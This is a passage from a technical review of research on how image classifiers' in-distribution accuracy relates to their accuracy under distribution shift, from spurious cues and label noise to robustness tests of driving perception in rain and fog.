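Planted cues can also make the relation between the two accuracies curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted their accuracy on a common kind of image against their accuracy on a rarer kind. On three datasets, the kind of image was also a misleading cue to the label, as in Waterbirds. The points for these datasets formed a curve, which the researchers call a "moon shape", even on a probit scale. On the three datasets without such a cue, the probit plot was close to a straight line. Strengthening the cue while keeping the number of images of each class and each kind fixed made the curve bend more. Along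 part of the curve, models that did better on the common images did consistently worse on the rare ones.

The curve is weaker evidence of reliance on the cue than it appears. Liang and colleagues compared all birds on water with all birds on land, and each background kept its usual mix of birds at test time. Suppose a model ignores the background and recognizes 95% of waterbirds but only 75% of landbirds. If 80% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 80% of those on land are landbirds, the model will be right on 91% of the water images and 79% of the land images. A theorem in the paper shows more generally that the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of image is proportional to the product of two quantities, the strength of the link between kind and label and the difference in accuracy between the two classes. The proof assumes that the input carries no further information about the kind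 of image once the class is known, so the gap can appear even in a model that cannot use the cue.

The experiments also confirmed that when networks rely on the same misleading cue, as in the yellow-raincoat example, estimates of OOD accuracy based on their agreement are too high.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) went further in *Accuracy on the wrong line* and made OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose by adding wrong labels to the training data. On Colored MNIST, one of their datasets, a network has to judge whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's color agreed with the label more often in training than in the OOD test. They flipped some training labels at random and trained networks of different widths until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy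 when many were.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained about 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading cue to what the image showed. The researchers corrupted training labels with probability 0.5.

| Misleading cue | Corrupted labels | Network fits every training label | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Rising |
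| Yes | Yes | Yes | Falling |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rising, but weaker |
| No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |

The networks in the third row did not fit every label because training stopped early, the penalty on large weights was stronger, or the network was smaller. In these experiments, neither the cue alone nor the wrong labels alone produced a falling trend.

The explanation involves nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. The true features cannot account for a wrong label, so a network that fits it has to memorize it using nuisance features. The weights on these may do little harm on ID data, but they leave the network exposed to any shift that changes those features. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that such a shift reverses a positive answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

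Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. γ is the average push of the shift against those weights, σ is its random spread, and C is the classifier's highest score on any input. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.25 and C is 10, the shift reverses at least 68% of positive answers with 100 nuisance features and at least 98% with 200.

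The theorem requires the shift to push against the classifier's weights. The researchers guaranteed this in their simulations by choosing the direction of the shift after training, which Miller and colleagues' theorem for two Gaussian classes rules out. As the shift became closer to perpendicular to the weights, OOD accuracy again rose with ID accuracy. The satellite experiment is better evidence because its OOD images came from an existing test set of later photographs, though few real datasets have so many wrong labels. In a simulation with 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. A company that labels its fleet's footage automatically therefore cannot assume that more footage will improve OOD accuracy.

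### Correcting a network when nobody knows the groups

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to know the cue and mark which images have it, though a rough guess at the cue may be enough. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to recognize hair color in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% when they gave group DRO labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

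Leaving a group off group DRO's list entirely is more serious. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training already meets the method's objective for the remaining groups, or the method can produce a network that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. If a driving company lists rain and darkness but not people lying in the road, the method gives it no assurance about how the network will handle people lying in the road.

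The paper also compares correction methods when users know all, some or none of the groups. Several methods that supposedly need no group labels still use them to choose training settings. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a second time with extra weight on the images that a first network got wrong. When its settings were chosen without group labels, it performed much worse than ordinary training on records of heart patients.

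In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) reran several correction methods under harsher conditions, with little data and very strong cues. The cues were also present in the validation set, the images used to choose between versions of a network. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally beat group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images just enough to change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. This ranking calls for some caution because Bender helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, and the study applied group DRO to networks that were already biased instead of using it from the start.

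Choosing between versions of a network was unreliable in this study because so few validation images had a cue that conflicted with the label. Waterbirds avoids this problem only because its makers balanced the validation set, and they warned that tuning would be noisier otherwise. If the set had the same proportions as the training data, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. Each image would then change a network's measured accuracy on this group by 7 points. For a network that was right 90% of the time, the standard error would be about 8 points, which is larger than most of the improvements engineers hope to detect.

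### How common are misleading cues in real data?

Planting a cue shows that networks will use it, but not how many such cues ordinary datasets contain. Ordinary datasets do contain some. In CelebA, gender and hair color are correlated without anyone having planted the link, and ordinary training gave 94.9% accuracy on average but 47.8% on the worst group. On a language task where words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, average accuracy was 82.8% and worst-group accuracy was 66.4%.

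Researchers chose these datasets because they already suspected a cue, so cues in broader collections may do less damage. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet with nine broad classes of object. It correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background and 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds from other images. The 6-point difference is much smaller than the gaps on Waterbirds, but it is an average over all the objects and could hide a few on which the network does far worse.

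These tests also find only the cues that someone thinks to check. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore developed OODSelect, which searches existing test data for inputs on which the usual trend fails, without anyone having to name the cue first.

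## Real test sets examined group by group and error by error

A rising trend across a whole test set can hide a falling trend in part of it. OODSelect searches for such a part in four steps:

1. Train many models on the ID data, varying their design, pre-training and training settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on fresh ID inputs.
3. Run every model on every OOD input and fill in a table with one row per model and one column per input, writing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
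4. Choose a subset size S and look for the S columns on which OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy.

A correlation of 1 means that the models lie exactly on a rising line (on the probit scale), and −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one. Nobody can try every subset, since there are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to choose even 10 images from a set of 6,122. The program instead gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to minimize

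correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to seven OOD test sets, training between 710 and 4,200 models for each task. In one task, models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether a patient had any abnormality, and were then tested on 71,433 X-rays from another source. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 on the full test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total. (Their detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of this size, so the strength of the negative correlation is uncertain.) For a wildlife camera at a new site, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 photographs and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. In PACS, where models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and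 are tested on sketches, only a small subset had a negative correlation (−0.30 on 250 of 3,929 sketches).

For each test set, the table gives the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot determine it. The last column is for a set of the same size containing the inputs that the most models got wrong.

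| Test set | Inputs | Correlation, all inputs | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumor images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Tumor images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
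| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

### Would any search find such groups?

A search through so many subsets might find a negative correlation by luck. Random subsets of the same sizes had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99. This shows that a negative correlation is unusual, but it doesn't rule out luck, because the random subsets weren't selected for low correlation.

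The held-out models are a much better check. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations. The falling trend still appeared in that last group, where it should have disappeared if the search had only picked up chance patterns in the first. The X-ray result also held, though more weakly, when the search and the final test used models from different design families.

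For X-rays and online comments, the selected inputs are clearly not just the hardest ones, since equally large sets of the most misclassified inputs had strongly positive correlations. For the everyday photographs, the selected and the hardest images had similar correlations, differing by less than the uncertainty in either. Very small sets of the hardest images are not a useful comparison, since their correlation is often exactly zero. This is presumably because nearly every model gets every image wrong, leaving no variation to correlate.

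Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same with rank correlation, but their figures only partly support this. For the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the falling trend. The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and the comments, and fairly good for the wildlife camera.

Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation. If a photograph of a car is labeled "truck", a better model is more likely to answer "car" and be marked wrong. Accuracy on mislabeled images therefore falls as models improve, as Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) note in *Deconstructing Distributions*. Wrong labels can hardly account for 77% of the X-rays, though they might account for 250 sketches. Models trained on images and text, with no further training on these datasets, provide some evidence against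 this explanation. Among them, higher ID accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, these models' accuracy on the selected images should also have fallen as their ID accuracy rose. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are robust, because both sets of images may be equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to them.

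A negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. Suppose that when ID accuracy rises by 10 points, accuracy falls by 1 point on 77% of the OOD images and rises by 20 points on the other 23%. Overall OOD accuracy rises by 3.8 points, and a hospital that chose the better model would lose very little accuracy on the larger group. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range runs from the sketches, where the evidence is poor, to the X-rays, where it is good. The correlations support a weaker claim, that better models tend to do somewhat worse on these inputs. In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the rising trend "can be" an artifact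 of pooling different inputs, which fits the evidence better than the "often" in their preprint.

The selected inputs are hard to characterize as a group. Normal X-rays made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so the balance of correct labels was almost unchanged. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or disorders of the lining of the lungs. But one category of lung-lining disorders accounted for 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to define the group. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or infrared scenes, while the others showed animals in the middle of the frame in daylight.

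Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the OOD images least similar to the training images, as measured by CLIP, but the correlations usually stayed positive. Searching for unusual images would not have found these groups, so a driving company that reviews its strangest footage may miss the footage on which its newer detector is worse than its old one. OODSelect could find that footage, but it would need labels for it and hundreds of trained detectors.

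### Trade-offs hidden by the choice of models

Teney and colleagues varied the models in the plot, whereas OODSelect varies the inputs. They used the tumor images on which Wenzel and colleagues had seen a vertical line or no trend. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained just the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Repeating each combination ten times gave 1,000 ordinary models.

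They also trained 24,000 deliberately varied ones. In each run, 24 copies of the last layer learned at the same time, with a penalty for resembling one another:

total loss = classification loss + λ · (sum over pairs of copies of ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ)

The gradient ∇gᵢ describes how copy i's answer would change if each feature of the image changed slightly. The product for a pair is large when both copies respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes the copies to respond to different features.

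Among the ordinary models that started from the same network, longer training usually brought slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were so small that the decline was often visible only on an enlarged plot. The varied models covered a much wider range, and their OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy, reached a peak and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how an earlier study could have missed this. They kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten starting networks together. The plot showed a vertical line instead of the falling trends. The starting networks differed considerably in overall OOD accuracy, so pooling them hid the decline within each one. Fixing the length of training had already removed most of that decline.

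Standard practice in choosing models can also hide a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Many researchers keep only the version of each network with the highest ID accuracy before looking for a relation with OOD accuracy, which discards the versions that could have shown the trade-off. In one benchmark whose makers did this, every method had 98% to 99% ID accuracy, and they reported no correlation.

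In experiments on five more datasets, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose in four, to differing extents. One of the four was Waterbirds, where researchers had planted the misleading cue, but another consisted of scientific papers from different years. On both, ID and OOD accuracy usually peaked at different points in training, so stopping at the ID peak may lose some OOD accuracy.

Nobody would deploy most of the deliberately varied models, and among ordinary models the trade-off on tumor images was slight. The trade-off also depends on the training method. Methods that build in extra knowledge about the tumor task have beaten both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments, so doctors don't necessarily have to choose between the two. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse trends are. Still, their results make it less reassuring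 that Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling trend across 172 dataset pairs, since Wenzel and colleagues did not look for one in this way.

### Networks that differ only by chance

When networks have nearly the same ID accuracy, the question is whether their accuracy on other data is also nearly the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. These networks should all have the same defect if the training data force every good network to rely on a misleading cue, but if the data allow several equally good solutions, which one a network learns will depend on chance.

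They illustrate the second case with an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days that a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.2. This fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, but it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 just as well. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at the peak is roughly

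1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

This is 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. More precise counts from the first few days would not help, because they only determine the growth rate.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the copies on the same images with heavy artificial corruption, such as pixelation or simulated snow. For some corruptions the standard deviation was about ten times as large, or roughly one point. If those accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 4.5 points apart.

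Accuracy on ordinary images did not usefully predict which copies would do best on corrupted ones. The correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero, as was the correlation between accuracy on one corruption and accuracy on another. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the spread in accuracy among copies was twice that on comparable ordinary images. For 30 copies of a larger network with 86.2% accuracy, it was five times as large. Those 30 copies all started from the same weights, pre-trained on 300 million images, so pre-training did not remove the problem.

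Under heavy corruption, all copies lose much more accuracy than the few points by which they differ. Most of the loss therefore comes from the data and the design, and chance adds a smaller part that ID testing cannot detect. Chance can account for more of the loss in other fields. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different but closely related genetic markers. The models' performance on British test subjects had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on non-British ones.

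A mathematical result in the same paper suggests that average performance on one OOD set can miss such differences. In a simplified network with random features, a small shift aimed at one trained copy could triple its error but leave another copy's error almost unchanged, although both had the same ID error. The second copy is also vulnerable, but to a different shift. Retraining a driving company's detector on the same data can therefore change how it behaves in snow even if its score on the usual test stays the same, so the company has to repeat the snow test.

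### One image at a time

A group average can still conceal how single images behave. Kaplun and colleagues plotted ImageNet networks' accuracy on all of ImageNet-V2, then on its dogs alone, and both rose steadily with ImageNet accuracy. Then they plotted one dog at a time. For a single image z, the accuracy profile is

A_z(p) = the probability that a network with overall accuracy p classifies z correctly

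Each profile was estimated by saving networks at many stages of training and repeating the training several times. By definition, the profiles must average to p over the ID test set, so if some images have falling profiles, others must have profiles that rise faster than average.

The profiles fell into four types:

- easy images, which even poor networks get right;
- hard images, which even the best networks get wrong;
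- compatible images, on which the chance of a right answer stays close to p;
- non-monotone images, on which better networks do worse over some range.

The same types appeared among OOD images. One easy image, for example, showed a shed painted to look like a school bus, with "school bus" as the correct label. Debatable labels caused some of the falling profiles. One photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also shows a soccer ball, and only the better networks answered "soccer ball". Other falling profiles could not be explained by debatable labels.

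Recht and colleagues explained the straight line with a simple model in which more skill helps on every image. Falling profiles contradict that model, so it can apparently fit the average while being wrong about many individual images. Kaplun and colleagues proved that two other theories of learning also rule out lasting declines of this kind when the theories' assumptions hold.

To show how far this can go, they built an OOD test set, CIFAR-10-Neg. They started with the test images of CINIC-10, where Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy rose almost perfectly in line with CIFAR-10 accuracy. To remove mislabeled and ambiguous images, they kept only those that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several small networks on CIFAR-10 and took, from each of the ten classes, the 100 images whose profiles fell the most. As networks improved from 60%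 to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 images dropped by about 20 points. Networks of a second design, which they had not used to select the images, showed the same decline.

The decline did not occur in networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with their accuracy on CIFAR-10, and falling profiles almost disappeared on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set too. So the images are not inherently confusing, and better pre-training can remove this sort of failure. CIFAR-10-Neg is therefore weaker evidence about current systems, which nearly always have extensive pre-training. Accuracies of 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 are also very low by modern standards. The profiles compare stages of training, so they don't show that a newer network will do worse than an older one on the same images once both are fully trained.

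The profiles also help show when different networks fail on the same inputs. Kaplun and colleagues compared the probabilities that two designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, gave to each possible answer at equal overall accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 had profiles much closer to those of a DenseNet-121 with the same training than to those of a pre-trained ResNet-18, so training data mattered far more than design. An earlier study they review found that even networks trained on different parts of the same data gave very similar answers.

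If a car maker wants a second detector to catch the first one's mistakes, training it on different data should therefore help more than only changing its design. The comparison also fits the earlier finding that CLIP correctly classified some images that every standard ImageNet model got wrong.

### Calculating the distance to the nearest mistake

The best evidence that ordinary-looking errors and bizarre ones have a common cause comes from adversarial examples, images with very small changes calculated to make a network err. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect such examples given how often networks err under random noise, although adversarial examples are often cited as proof that networks have strange hidden flaws.

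Take an image that a network classifies correctly, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its pixel values. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. The argument assumes that the noise does not change the right answer and that, near this image, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Then:

1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry a copy across it.
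2. That part has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.
3. If the wall is at distance d, a copy crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ).

Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is σ√3072, or 5.54, away. The nearest mistake is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though 99% of those copies are classified correctly. This is possible because random noise in so many dimensions almost never points directly at the boundary, while someone who knows where the boundary is can move the image straight toward it.

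Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and searched separately for the nearest mistake. Most images were close to the predicted relation. For example, one network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such mistake is at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. A search that allowed any wrong answer found a much closer mistake, at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong answer guarantees nothing about the others.

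One version of the result holds whatever the shape of the region where the network errs. A theorem about the normal distribution implies that at least half of the *noisy* copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. A flat boundary is the best case. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, no network can keep its mistakes more than 0.23 away from most noisy images. Here frequent errors limit how well a network can resist a calculated attack, and the only way to raise that limit is to reduce those errors.

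The connection between the two kinds of error is much less useful for other shifts. Training an ImageNet network on noisy images raised its accuracy under the same type of noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy in artificial fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. A CIFAR-10 network trained against adversarial examples had 55.3% accuracy on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. The ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of the noisiest images correctly, but only 10% of them after compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

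The assumption of a flat boundary can also fail. Ford and colleagues found one network for handwritten digits that resisted small calculated changes without doing any better under random noise. A failure in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the boundary is flat and the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, halving the noise should reduce the error rate to less than two in a million. But if one noisy copy in 10,000 at the lower noise level also falls into a separate pocket of mistakes, the true error rate would be about 60 times the calculated one, and a measurement at the higher noise level might not reveal the pocket.

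Some evidence suggests that many adversarial mistakes differ in kind from ordinary ones. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known boundary between classes and almost unlimited training data. The network's ordinary test errors were close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only adversarial images that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining ones resembled ordinary errors. Training with random noise had a similar effect.

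On this evidence, the answer depends on whether an unfamiliar input could have come from the training source. Mistakes on unusual but possible images look like ordinary mistakes, while most of the inexcusable ones are on images the source would never produce. Even without an attacker, a dirty lens or a compression fault can turn a car's camera images into ones the source would never produce. However, the task was artificial, and the test can't be repeated on real photographs because they have no known boundary.

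### How much of the extra error is ordinary error enlarged?

For small photographs there is a rough answer. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured how confusing each image was to a collection of networks with the same design, trained from different starting points. If the networks give class j an average probability p_j, the entropy of their answer is

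−Σ p_j ln p_j

The entropy is 0 when they all agree with complete certainty, 0.69 when they are evenly split between two classes, and 2.30 when they are evenly split among ten. An image's confusion score is this entropy averaged over all of training, and it requires no label.

| Test set | Average confusion score | Accuracy of the networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test set | 0.357 | 83% |
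| CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

Şimşek and colleagues then grouped each test set's images by confusion score. On images that caused little confusion, the networks made about as many mistakes in the OOD sets as in the ordinary one. Most of the drop in accuracy came from highly confusing images, which were more common in the OOD sets.

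As in the earlier example of distant pedestrians in fog, a larger share of hard images raises the error rate even if the network does no worse on any one kind of image.

The researchers used this to forecast OOD accuracy without OOD labels. They measured ID accuracy in 40 groups of images and weighted each group by its share of the OOD set. The forecasts lay along a line, as real accuracies do. They were most accurate for CIFAR-10.1 and least accurate for CINIC-10, which has the most wrong labels. However, the forecasts were too low when the scores came from very early in training and too high when they came from late in training. Scores from the fifth pass through the data worked best, but someone without OOD labels would not have known to choose that pass.

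On rebuilt test sets like CIFAR-10.1, then, most of the extra error looks like more of the error networks already make in distribution. This doesn't prove that the errors have a common cause under every shift, because the score depends on how the networks respond to the OOD image itself. If fog or a dirty lens made a clear image confusing for an entirely new reason, the method would still count it as one more confusing image. The method can show that networks are unsure more often, but the reason may differ between test sets.

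The remaining errors were on images that caused little confusion, where nearly all the networks confidently gave the same wrong answer. In some cases the label was wrong rather than the networks, as with cars labeled "truck". Other errors came from misleading cues that nobody had planted. The networks mistook planes above the sea for ships, dogs with pointed ears for cats, and birds with open wings against a blue sky for planes. Averaging the answers of several networks helped the ResNets mainly on confusing images, because networks that rely on the same misleading cue make the same mistakes.

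Such errors accounted for less than half of the drop in accuracy, but they may matter disproportionately. A car can slow down when its networks label an object ahead differently, but it gets no such warning if they all label a person in a yellow raincoat as a road sign.

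## Tests of driving perception in bad weather and on unfamiliar objects

The networks that mistook planes above the sea for ships only had to label whole photographs. A car's perception software must also find each object and judge where it is. Researchers have tested such software on ordinary road scenes altered to be harder to see, and on scenes containing objects it wasn't trained to label.

### How testers score a detector

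A typical camera detector draws many boxes on an image. It gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1 and a class from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist. A box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps enough with a box that a person has drawn. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one of them. KITTI, a widely used collection of German street scenes, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, using volume instead of area for three-dimensional boxes.

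Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector draws four boxes, which are correct, correct, wrong and correct, in order of decreasing confidence. Precision is 100% at recalls of 25% and 50%. To reach a recall of 75%, the detector must accept all four boxes, so precision drops to 75%. It never finds the fourth pedestrian, so precision at 100% recall counts as zero. The AP is the mean of these four precision values, or 0.69.

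The AP would be the same wherever the fourth pedestrian stood, even in the car's lane. It would also be the same whether a detector's misses occurred in isolated video frames, where the next frame can correct the error, or in one long run of frames as the car approached somebody.

### Familiar scenes with simulated weather and sensor faults

Dong (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, created KITTI-C and nuScenes-C by applying up to 27 corruptions, from snow to vibrating sensors, to KITTI and the larger nuScenes dataset, which has six cameras and lidar. The table shows the average precision (AP, from 0 to 100) for cars in KITTI for the eight detectors that use lidar.

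| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv | Camera and lidar | 85.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 84.4 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| EPNet | Camera and lidar | 82.7 | 34.6 | 44.4 | 69.7 |
| Part-A² | Lidar | 82.5 | 42.7 | 71.6 | 76.5 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 81.6 | 52.3 | 74.1 | 78.3 |
| PointRCNN | Lidar | 80.6 | 50.4 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
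| 3DSSD | Lidar | 80.0 | 27.1 | 45.9 | 26.1 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 78.4 | 36.5 | 64.3 | 62.3 |

Dong concludes that robustness largely follows clean accuracy. This holds for the averages over all corruptions, where only two pairs of neighbors among the six lidar-only detectors swapped places, but much less for particular kinds of weather. Focals Conv, the best detector on clean data, came seventh of eight in fog. The clean scores span less than 8 points and the fog scores span 35, so a small advantage on clean data does little to predict performance in fog. The order held better on nuScenes, but the ten detectors' clean scores there ranged from 23 to 68, and differences that large are hard to reverse.

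The size of the loss depended heavily on the training data. In simulated snow, all eight detectors in the table lost more than 35% of their clean score, while CenterPoint, a lidar detector trained on nuScenes, lost only 6%. Dong attributes this to the bad weather, such as rain, already in nuScenes. The camera-only detectors trained on nuScenes still lost 85% to 92% in snow.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 perception models, nearly all camera-only, on their own corrupted version of nuScenes. They also call it nuScenes-C, but its scores are not comparable with Dong's. They report a strong correlation between clean and corrupted performance. But for the 22 detectors with a full breakdown, their scores give a correlation of about 0.69, or an R² of 0.48, far below the values above 0.99 for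 rebuilt image test sets. Including a few much weaker detectors, which the breakdown omits, would raise the correlation.

Detectors that scored higher on clean scenes did not consistently keep a larger share of their score under corruption. Sparse4D scored 0.544 on clean scenes and DETR3D scored 0.422, but Sparse4D kept 55% of its score under corruption and DETR3D kept 71%, so both averaged 0.30. In the dark, one version of BEVerse fell from 0.467 to 0.06, while DETR3D still scored 0.28.

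Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, found the same pattern in 34 lidar models. Corruption error often fell as clean accuracy rose, but the share of accuracy that models kept under corruption stayed flat or fell. The ranking of models also depended on the sensor. They simulated faults such as crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up pulses from another car's lidar. Under crosstalk, GFNet, a network that labels each lidar point, had twice the error of a baseline network on one dataset and less than half on another.

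### How far away a detector works in rain

For braking, the distance at which a detector first becomes dependable matters more than its average score. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measured this on a test track in Virginia with artificial rain. They multiplied each box's IoU by its confidence to get a quality score y, and defined the reliable distance as

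the largest distance x at which P(y > t) > p

Here t is the quality required and p is how often the detector must reach it. The table gives the average distance over many values of t and p for a parked red car, along with the AP for images in which the car appeared large because it was close.

| Detector | Reliable distance, clear day | Reliable distance, rainy night | AP for large images of the car, clear day | AP for large images of the car, rainy night |
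|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 3.8 m | 0.956 | 0.645 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 29.6 m | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 m | 23.8 m | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| DyHead | 71.0 m | 21.5 m | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 37.3 m | 0.956 | 0.968 |

The best and worst detectors on a clear day swapped places on a rainy night, while the other three kept their order. The last two columns help explain the swap. On a clear day, all five detected the close car equally well, and Deformable DETR led because it was better at detecting the distant one. On a rainy night, it began to miss the close car too, while the others did not. This is a real case of the second version of the earlier fog example, in which bad conditions caused a type of miss that ordinary testing had not revealed.

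The detector with the highest average precision (AP) was not the most dependable on the rainy night either. DyHead had the highest AP at an IoU of 0.5 (0.362, against 0.288 for GLIP), but GLIP's reliable distance was nearly twice as long.

The experiment was small, with one car and one pedestrian dummy. It included no tests on a clear night, so it cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. The rain was also very heavy, although the paper gives its rate as 64 mm per hour in one place and 20 or 40 in another. Artificial rain may not affect sensors the way natural rain does. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes checking artificial rain against natural rain by comparing the raindrops and the lidar points that a target returns.

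The dummy was much harder to detect than the car. GLIP had the longest reliable detection range for it, at 27 meters on a clear day and 24 meters on a rainy night. Deformable DETR's range fell from 25 meters to under 5. The team had wrapped the dummy in a plastic poncho to keep it dry. The poncho made the dummy easier to detect, so they left it on in every run to keep the comparison fair.

Most of the misses involved people who appeared small in the image. A 1.2-meter child at 30 meters takes up as much of the image's height as a 1.8-meter adult at 45 meters, so a detector would probably find children later than adults. A test with a single dummy cannot confirm this or show whether skin tone or posture makes a difference.

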